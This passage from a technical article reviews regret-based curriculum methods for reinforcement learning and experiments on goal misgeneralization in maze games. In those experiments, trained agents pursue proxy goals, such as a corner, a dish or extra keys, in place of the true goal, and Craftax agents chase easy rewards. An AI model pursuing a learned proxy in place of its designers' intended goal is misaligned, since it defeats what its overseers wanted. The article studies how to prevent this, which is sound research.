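|---|---|---|
| Domain randomization | 76% | 52% |
| Sampling for Learnability | 88% | 68% |
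| Level replay with PVL | 75% | 3% |
| Level replay with MaxMC | 83% | 29% |
| Level replay with MNA | 92% | 84% |
| ACCEL with PVL | 87% | 45% |
| ACCEL with MaxMC | 86% | 72% |
| ACCEL with MNA | 91% | 90% |

Level replay with PVL or MaxMC did much worse than training on random levels when the test required the key, so an adversary that estimates regret poorly can be worse than no adversary. With MNA, the same replay method outperformed random levels by 32 percentage points.

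In Sokoban, however, MaxMC outperformed MNA in both level replay and ACCEL. Most random Sokoban levels are impossible, and the paper suggests that many of the solvable ones are hard anyway, so a score that favors especially hard levels helps less.

The same paper also introduces a learned generator, DEGen, which fills in each part of a maze only when the agent first sees it. The generator gets a reward for each part, based on the agent's estimated regret in the steps that follow, instead of one reward for the whole maze. With MNA as the score, DEGen's agents solved 96% of the ordinary test mazes and 93% of those that require the key. DEGen's advantage grew with the size of the training mazes. On 21-by-21 mazes with keys, its agents solved 80% of the test set, compared with 43% for level replay and 31% for ACCEL, all with MNA. Random sampling and random edits rarely produce a maze this large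 that needs the key. DEGen takes about four times as long to train, and it works only if the system can tell which parameters affect what the agent currently sees.

Cho, Im and colleagues (2025), in *TRACED*, instead extend PVL. They split the regret of a single action into the error in the predicted optimal value, the difference in immediate reward and the difference in future value. PVL covers only the first. The difference in future value depends partly on how well the system understands the consequences of actions, so they train a second network to predict the next state and add its average error to the score:

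estimated regret = PVL + a × average prediction error

The weight a is a positive constant. Their method also favours levels where training seems to help on other levels. After training on a level, it measures how much the estimated regret of the levels it replays next has fallen, and adds that decrease to the priority of the level it trained on. The rest of the procedure is the same as in ACCEL.

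On 12 unfamiliar mazes, TRACED's average solve rate was 22% higher than ACCEL's in relative terms after the same 10,000 updates, though training took about 6% longer. In a two-legged walking task, TRACED's average return over six test terrains was 90 out of a possible 300, compared with 50 for ACCEL. On 51-by-51 mazes, TRACED solved 27% after 10,000 updates and ACCEL solved 20% after 20,000, but results varied so much between runs that the difference means little.

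Prediction error is an imperfect guide to regret. Cho and colleagues prove that it gives an upper limit on the part of the future-value gap that comes from misunderstanding the environment. A level can therefore be unpredictable without any regret, such as a maze with flickering lights where the mouse always finds the cheese. So the weight given to prediction error matters. In one comparison, the average solve rate was 60% without prediction error, 70% with a weight of 1, and 7% with a weight of 100. For the corner-seeker in level B, an unfamiliar layout might produce enough prediction error to keep the level in the buffer, even though PVL, MaxMC, max-latest and MNA all give it a score of 0. An unfamiliar impossible maze could stay in the buffer for the same reason.

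### Whether training reaches an equilibrium

The guarantees for PAIRED, PLR⊥ and ACCEL all assume that training reaches a Nash equilibrium, but the algorithms don't ensure that it does. In the T-shaped maze where the agent can't see whether the goal is on the left or the right, the equilibrium policy goes left or right with equal probability. If the agent instead always goes left, the adversary responds with mazes where the goal is on the right, the agent learns to go right, and the adversary switches back. This cycle can continue indefinitely, and the policy at the end of training then has a worst-case regret of 2 instead of the equilibrium policy's 1.

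Monette and colleagues give the adversary a bonus for spreading its choices, which makes such cycles less likely. Suppose the agent goes left 55% of the time, so its regret is 0.9 if the goal is on the left and 1.1 if it is on the right. Without the bonus, the adversary always puts the goal on the right. With a bonus weight of 0.1, it does so 88% of the time, and this falls to 60% when the agent goes left 51% of the time. The adversary's choices therefore become more even as the policy approaches the coin flip, instead of switching abruptly between always left and always right.

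The convergence proof rules out only large gains from small changes, so a policy could still have high regret if correcting it would take a large change. The proof also doesn't ensure that the regret estimate is accurate. If the estimate is wrongly 0 in level B, an adversary that converges while maximising it has converged to the wrong levels.

In Cho and colleagues' longest maze runs, which lasted 45,000 updates, the performance of both TRACED and ACCEL oscillated after it had seemed to converge. This is one reason they report TRACED's results at 10,000 updates. Each method was run only once at this length, so it is hard to say how common such oscillations are.

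### Levels written by language models

The methods described so far change a fixed list of parameters, such as wall positions or the height of stairs. A language model can instead write the program for a level, which lets it change the rules as well as the layout. Two systems from 2026 do this, but neither selects levels by regret.

*Dreaming in Code* trains an agent for Craftax, a survival game in which players gather resources, make tools and fight monsters on successive dungeon floors. A language model writes new levels as Python code, which can change the starting equipment, the damage that monsters do or the conditions for reaching the next floor. The system scores levels by learnability, a choice based on Rutherford and colleagues' findings. To create a new level, it picks an existing one that the agent solves at least half the time but whose previous variants the agent solves less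 than a quarter of the time. It then prompts the language model for another variant, including the agent's success rates as context. A fifth of training takes place in the full game, so that the agent doesn't specialise in the invented levels.

The agent's average return was 17% higher than that of the strongest alternative, and it sometimes won late-game fights that the other methods never won. The designers also had to get agents to pursue each level's goal, because Craftax gives frequent rewards for simple things such as eating, and agents collected these instead. A low success rate could then mean either that the level was too hard or that the agent was ignoring its goal, and the language model couldn't distinguish the two cases. The designers therefore added a bonus for completing the goal, worth at least twice the agent's recent return in the full game.

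In *COvolve* (Sygkounas, Hazra and colleagues, 2026), a language model (GPT-5.2) writes both the levels and the policies as Python programs. In each round, the model proposes several changes to the latest level, and the system keeps the version with the lowest success rate. The model then writes a new policy for that level. The system tests every policy on every level and calculates the mixture of policies with the highest average success rate on its worst level. At the start of each episode, the system draws one policy from this mixture.

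This is maximin return over the levels so far, and its solution is a mixed act. An impossible level would always be selected, so Sygkounas and colleagues use hand-written checks to reject mazes that have no solution. They suggest that future versions could use regret to avoid such levels.

In both systems, the language model designs the training while its own weights stay fixed. The learner in Craftax is a conventional reinforcement learning agent, and the policies in *COvolve* are short programs. A regret-based version of either would still need an estimate of the best achievable return in each new level. This estimate may be harder to get when the language model can also change the rules, because a graph algorithm written for one set of mazes won't necessarily work in the next level.

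## Grid-world experiments comparing the objectives

Small mazes are convenient for comparing the two objectives because a program can calculate the best achievable return and the designer controls how many training levels expose the proxy goal. Abdel Sadek and colleagues built three maze games and trained policies in them with one method that optimizes average return and four that approximate minimax regret.

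### Three games with a known proxy goal

Each game uses a 13-by-13 grid where squares have a 25% chance of holding a wall. Episodes last at most 128 steps. Cheese in the Corner is the mouse maze from the earlier examples.

Cheese on a Dish adds a dish to the maze. The mouse earns a reward of 1 for reaching the cheese and nothing for reaching the dish, but the episode ends when it reaches either one. In most training levels the cheese is on the dish, and a mouse that always heads for the dish does perfectly in those levels but earns nothing when the two are apart.

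In Keys and Chests, the mouse earns a reward of 1 for each chest it opens and needs a key for each. Most training levels have three keys and ten chests. The distinguishing levels have ten keys and three chests, so most of the keys are useless. The proxy goal rewards the mouse for collecting keys as well as for opening chests. These levels fit the formal definitions only approximately, because even with three keys, a mouse that values keys for their own sake may detour to collect one and open its first chest a little late.

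All three games are simplified versions of mazes in which Langosco and colleagues had demonstrated goal misgeneralization with no distinguishing levels in training.

| | Cheese in the Corner | Cheese on a Dish | Keys and Chests |
|---|---|---|---|
| True goal | Reach the cheese | Reach the cheese | Open chests |
| Proxy goal | Reach the top-left corner | Reach the dish | Collect keys as well as open chests |
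| Ordinary levels | Cheese in the corner | Cheese on the dish | 3 keys, 10 chests |
| Distinguishing levels | Cheese elsewhere | Cheese and dish apart | 10 keys, 3 chests |
| Training steps | 200 million | 200 million | 400 million |
| Random seeds | 8 | 3 | 5 |

### Mixing in distinguishing levels

Each game has one generator for ordinary levels and another for distinguishing levels. A share α of the training levels came from the distinguishing generator. The researchers set α to 0%, 100%, and nine values from 0.001% to 10%. After training, they ran each policy for 512 steps on 256 levels from the distinguishing generator, which makes β close to 1.

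In Cheese in the Corner, about 7% of the mazes from the distinguishing generator are unsolvable, so even a perfect policy can't average a score of 1 on this test. The researchers therefore treat the score of policies trained at an α of 100% as the highest to expect.

They compared five training methods:

- domain randomization, which draws fresh levels from the training distribution
- PLR⊥, which replays stored levels with high estimated regret, with the max-latest estimator
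- PLR⊥ with the oracle-latest estimator
- ACCEL, which also edits the stored levels, with the max-latest estimator
- ACCEL with the oracle-latest estimator

The max-latest estimator uses the highest return achieved so far in a level as its benchmark, while the oracle uses the true best return. All five methods used the same type of network and the same learning algorithm, and their policies learned from the same number of steps. In the main experiments, ACCEL's edits could add or remove walls and move the mouse's starting point, but they never moved the cheese or changed the number of keys and chests. The five methods, eleven values of α, and 16 seeds across the three games gave 880 training runs.

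At the lowest values of α, a policy rarely encounters a distinguishing level. The system runs 256 copies of the game for 128 steps between updates. If each copy gets one new level per update, domain randomization uses about 1.6 million levels in 200 million steps. At an α of 0.001%, only about 16 of those levels come from the distinguishing generator.

### How common distinguishing levels had to be

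Agents trained with domain randomization misgeneralized in Cheese in the Corner and Keys and Chests until distinguishing levels made up about 10% of training. In Cheese on a Dish, about 1% was enough to prevent this.

This fits Theorem 1, although the theorem says only that a near-optimal policy can misgeneralize and doesn't predict the thresholds.

In each game, regret-based methods prevented goal misgeneralization at some values of α where domain randomization failed. In Cheese in the Corner, all four succeeded at 1%, and some succeeded at lower values. ACCEL with the oracle was the most robust, succeeding in all three games at every positive α tested, down to 0.001%. ACCEL samples about as many new levels as domain randomization, so at 0.001% in the two cheese games it received only roughly 16 samples from the distinguishing generator, but it could replay them and edit them into many similar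 levels.

PLR⊥ with the max-latest estimator was the least robust of the four overall. At α = 0, even ACCEL with the oracle failed, because neither its generator nor its edits could produce a distinguishing level. The failures at low α show that these adversaries fall short of the perfect one that Theorem 2 assumes.

### Which levels the adversaries chose

The researchers also measured the share of distinguishing levels among those each adversary chose, averaged over training. In Cheese in the Corner and Cheese on a Dish, all four adversaries chose distinguishing levels more often than the generator produced them. In Keys and Chests, only the two adversaries with the oracle did. The share fell as α fell, since an adversary can't store or copy a level it has never seen.

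These measurements support the explanation that regret-based training makes rare levels common enough for the policy to learn from them. The average over training may understate how well an adversary did this, because once a policy solves the distinguishing levels, its regret on them is low and the adversary tends to choose them less often.

The max-latest estimator misses a distinguishing level until the policy has done well in it at least once. Here the adversary scores a new level after only 128 steps, the length of one full episode, so a mouse that walks to the corner and stays there gets a single attempt. In the two cheese games, a mouse can at least find the cheese by chance.

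### Wrong goal or poor navigation

A low score on distinguishing levels could simply mean that the mouse is bad at mazes. To rule this out, Abdel Sadek and colleagues also measured how well each policy did on ordinary levels and how well it did on distinguishing levels when scored by the proxy goal.

In the two cheese games, every method got a high return on ordinary levels at every α. The same was true in Keys and Chests, except at an α of 100%, where the policies had never trained on a level with few keys and many chests. On distinguishing levels, proxy scores tended to be high where true scores were low, so the policies could still navigate but were going to the wrong place.

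This evidence is strongest in Cheese on a Dish. Reaching the dish ends the episode, so when the two objects are apart, the mouse can get only one of them. In Cheese in the Corner, however, a mouse can visit the corner and then go on to the cheese.

Keys and Chests has no obvious way to score the proxy goal, so the researchers measured the average number of keys the mouse carried. With at most three chests to open, carrying more than three keys suggests that it is collecting too many. The discount factor was 0.999, so a detour for extra keys that delays opening every chest by 50 steps lowers the return by only about 5%. A policy loses a large part of its return only if time runs out while chests are still unopened.

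### A flexible adversary with a bad estimate

In Keys and Chests, ACCEL with the max-latest estimator did worse than domain randomization, even though ACCEL was the more flexible adversary.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues attribute this to the scarcity of chests in distinguishing levels. A mouse with a key opens a chest by walking onto it, so it will sometimes score well by accident in a maze with ten chests, but is much less likely to in a maze with three. Without a lucky high score, the estimator doesn't detect that a better result was possible.

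Suppose a mouse in a level with ten keys and three chests usually opens one chest. It could have opened all three, so its true regret is about 2, ignoring discounting, but its estimated regret is 0 because it has never opened more than one. In an ordinary level, it opens two chests on average and has once opened three, so its true and estimated regret are both about 1. The adversary keeps the ordinary level because its estimated regret is higher, and drops the first level, which would have corrected the policy.

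With these estimates, ACCEL's edits can make things worse, because they fill the buffer with variants of the ordinary level. The estimates also skewed PLR⊥'s choice of levels, but less so. ACCEL did well in the same game with the oracle, so the problem was the estimate, not the editing.

The oracle is feasible only because the game is small. In each level, the mouse can open at most three chests, which leaves 21,600 possible orders for collecting keys and opening chests. The program calculates the shortest paths between the objects, works out the return for every order and takes the highest. With more keys and chests, the number of orders would grow very quickly.

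### Blind spots

To look for cheese positions where a policy fails, the researchers took one Cheese in the Corner policy from each combination of method and α and tested it in a single maze with the cheese in each of 122 positions. Policies generally did well in more positions when α was higher or the method more advanced. But some still had blind spots, where the mouse did badly with the cheese in one position despite doing well with it in others.

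A mouse that fails in even one place has high worst-case regret, so these policies are not close to the minimax-regret optimum, even if their average scores are good.

One likely cause is that ACCEL's edits never moved the cheese. At an α of 0.001%, a run samples only about 16 mazes from the distinguishing generator, so the policy trains with the cheese in at most about 16 places outside the corner and has to generalise from those to the rest of the grid.

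### Training without any distinguishing levels

The main version of ACCEL can't create a distinguishing level from an ordinary one. Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared it with three other versions. All four make twelve small changes to a level each time, but they differ in whether those changes can turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one. In Cheese in the Corner, they work as follows:

- **Cheese stays put (the main version).** An edited copy of a distinguishing maze normally stays distinguishing, so the adversary can multiply the few it has found.
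- **Cheese always redrawn.** The last edit puts the cheese in a random place with probability α and in the corner otherwise. At an α of 1%, about 99% of edited copies have the cheese in the corner, whatever the original looked like.
- **Cheese sometimes redrawn.** Each edit has a one-in-twelve chance of redrawing the cheese in this way. About 35% of edited copies keep the cheese where it was.
- **Cheese always random.** The last edit puts the cheese in a random place, regardless of α.

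The version of ACCEL that always redraws the cheese according to α did worse than the main version, and the version that sometimes redraws it fell between the two. This suggests that much of ACCEL's advantage comes from copying distinguishing levels once it has found them. In Keys and Chests with the max-latest estimator, the intermediate version did as badly as the main one.

When α is 0, the training distribution contains no distinguishing levels. Only the version with random cheese could still fill its buffer with them, and it did so with both estimators. This version can prevent goal misgeneralization even in this setting.

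The comparison with domain randomization is unfair because the edits provide distinguishing levels that domain randomization lacks. A designer who can write an edit that moves the cheese could also add mazes with randomly placed cheese to ordinary training. The researchers treated this version as a baseline and expected it to perform about as well as training at an α of 100%.

### Maximin training

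The researchers also trained policies for maximin return. They kept PLR⊥ and two versions of ACCEL but replaced the regret estimate with the negative of the policy's average return, so the adversary stored the levels where the policy scored lowest. They ran these experiments in Cheese in the Corner and Keys and Chests with five seeds each.

The resulting policies did badly on both distinguishing and ordinary levels. The buffers quickly filled with levels where the policy scored 0. In Cheese in the Corner, for most values of α, about 80% of stored mazes were unsolvable, compared with about 18% of mazes from the ordinary generator.

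The paper also gives a figure of around 50% for an α of 0, which seems to be a mistake. According to the same sentence, the share of unsolvable mazes falls as α rises, so it should be lowest at the highest α. The distinguishing generator also produces fewer unsolvable mazes, about 7%, because walls can block a corner more easily than a square in the middle. Both points suggest that the 50% figure belongs to an α of 100%.

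Abdel Sadek and colleagues think the failure happened mainly because the policy hardly ever received a reward and so had nothing to learn from. This is a different problem from the one in their theorem about maximin, which concerns policies that are optimal under the objective. A fairer test of the objective would remove the unsolvable mazes first, as *COvolve* does.

### Whether extra computation explains the advantage

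Regret-based methods use more computation than domain randomization. The policy learns from the same number of steps, but the adversary also has to run it in new or edited levels to estimate its regret. For every batch of steps that the policy learns from, PLR⊥ runs about two more batches to score new levels, and ACCEL runs one on new levels and one on edited levels. Both use about 600 million steps in total when the policy learns from 200 million. In the two cheese games, a run took about 80 minutes on one GPU, compared with 40 for domain randomization. In Keys and Chests, the times were 110 and 60 minutes.

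Domain randomization might do just as well given the same resources, so the researchers tested the effect of longer training by running it for 1,500 million steps in Cheese on a Dish, the game where it had done best. This is 2.5 times the total steps in a regret-based run and would take about five hours at the same speed.

With extra training at an α of 0.1%, domain randomization gradually stopped misgeneralizing. At lower values of α, it improved more slowly, and even after 1,500 million steps it did not match what most regret-based methods had achieved within 200 million. In this game, extra experience alone therefore doesn't explain the advantage of regret-based training when distinguishing levels are very rare.

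Domain randomization might still catch up with more training. At an α of 0.001%, the long run includes only about 117 levels from the distinguishing generator, fewer than a normal run includes at 0.01%. Sampling as many of these levels as a normal run does at 1% would take 200 billion steps, or about four weeks at the same speed. The researchers ran this test only in Cheese on a Dish, so the effect of longer training in the other two games remains untested.

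How much the extra steps matter also depends on the environment. *jaxgmg*, an open-source library that includes games with the same three names, can simulate about 3.2 million steps per second of Cheese in the Corner on a laptop when the mouse moves at random. In a slow simulator, where running the environment takes most of the training time, three times as many steps would take nearly three times as long. On a physical robot, the extra steps could also cause more wear and accidents.

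### Making the proxy easier to see

In Cheese on a Dish, the policy observes several grids, each marking where one kind of object is. One grid shows the cheese, but in the main experiments six identical grids show the dish. Abdel Sadek and colleagues added these copies to make the policy more likely to rely on the dish and to get a clearer case of goal misgeneralization as a result.

They then varied the number of dish grids from 1 to 24, with α between 0.03% and 1%. With a single dish grid, all the methods, including domain randomization, were fairly robust even at the low end of the α range. Adding dish grids made domain randomization much more likely to misgeneralize but had little effect on the regret-based methods. The adversaries chose distinguishing levels about equally often regardless of the number of dish grids.

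The 1% threshold for domain randomization in this game therefore depends partly on how the researchers presented the dish. If the proxy is no easier to notice than the true goal, domain randomization may need far fewer distinguishing levels. The case for regret-based training is stronger when the proxy is more prominent than the true goal, but a designer who doesn't know what the proxy is can't tell in advance how prominent it will be.

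### Distinguishing levels that cover only part of the grid

In the main experiments, the cheese could be anywhere in distinguishing mazes. In another experiment, the researchers restricted the cheese in these mazes to a square region around the top-left corner during training, then tested the policies with the cheese anywhere in the maze. They used the max-latest estimator and again varied α from 0.03% to 1%.

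Domain randomization got a low return whatever the size of the region. This isn't surprising, because in this game it had needed an α of about 10% even when the cheese could be anywhere. The regret-based methods could still make the restricted levels more common, and in some cases this was enough to prevent goal misgeneralization.

Theorem 2 doesn't cover this result for PLR⊥, because mazes with cheese outside the region are outside its level space. Success there means the network generalised from nearby positions. The evidence is also limited, since three of the four values of α had only one seed.

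### Small mazes, few seeds and an oracle

ACCEL worked at an α of 0.001% in every game, but this result, the most impressive one, depends on an oracle that designers don't have for most real tasks. With the max-latest estimator, which needs no special knowledge of the game, regret-based training still did better than domain randomization in the two cheese games, but it could do worse in Keys and Chests.

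Keys and Chests is the most complex of the three games, so the estimation problem may be more serious in realistic tasks. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* similarly argues that current regret estimates fail to identify challenging levels and that this gets worse as environments grow. The paper's tests of its own estimator, MNA, measured how many mazes an agent could solve rather than which of two goals it pursued, so they don't show whether MNA would have prevented the failure in Keys and Chests.

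The researchers chose the proxy goals and knew which levels would expose them. The training methods didn't use this knowledge, but it shaped the experiments. Each game has one main proxy and a clear division between ordinary and distinguishing levels, whereas a real task might have many proxies that fail in different levels. The rewards were also correct in every level, including the rare ones.

Three to eight seeds are enough to show a large difference between average scores, but they could easily miss a rare failure. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) began by trying to reproduce the maze experiment that inspired Cheese on a Dish, using the same code and settings. It found outliers, on the order of 1 in 500, in how agents learned to solve a task. If one training run in 500 produced an unusual policy, eight seeds would have about a 1.6% chance of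 including one.

More varied games would help to test how general the results are. *jaxgmg* also includes Monster World, Lava Land and a game about following a leader. However, its documentation describes the library as unfinished, and its training code so far supports only Cheese in the Corner. The leader game would be a useful addition because its proxy is another character's behaviour rather than a fixed place or object.
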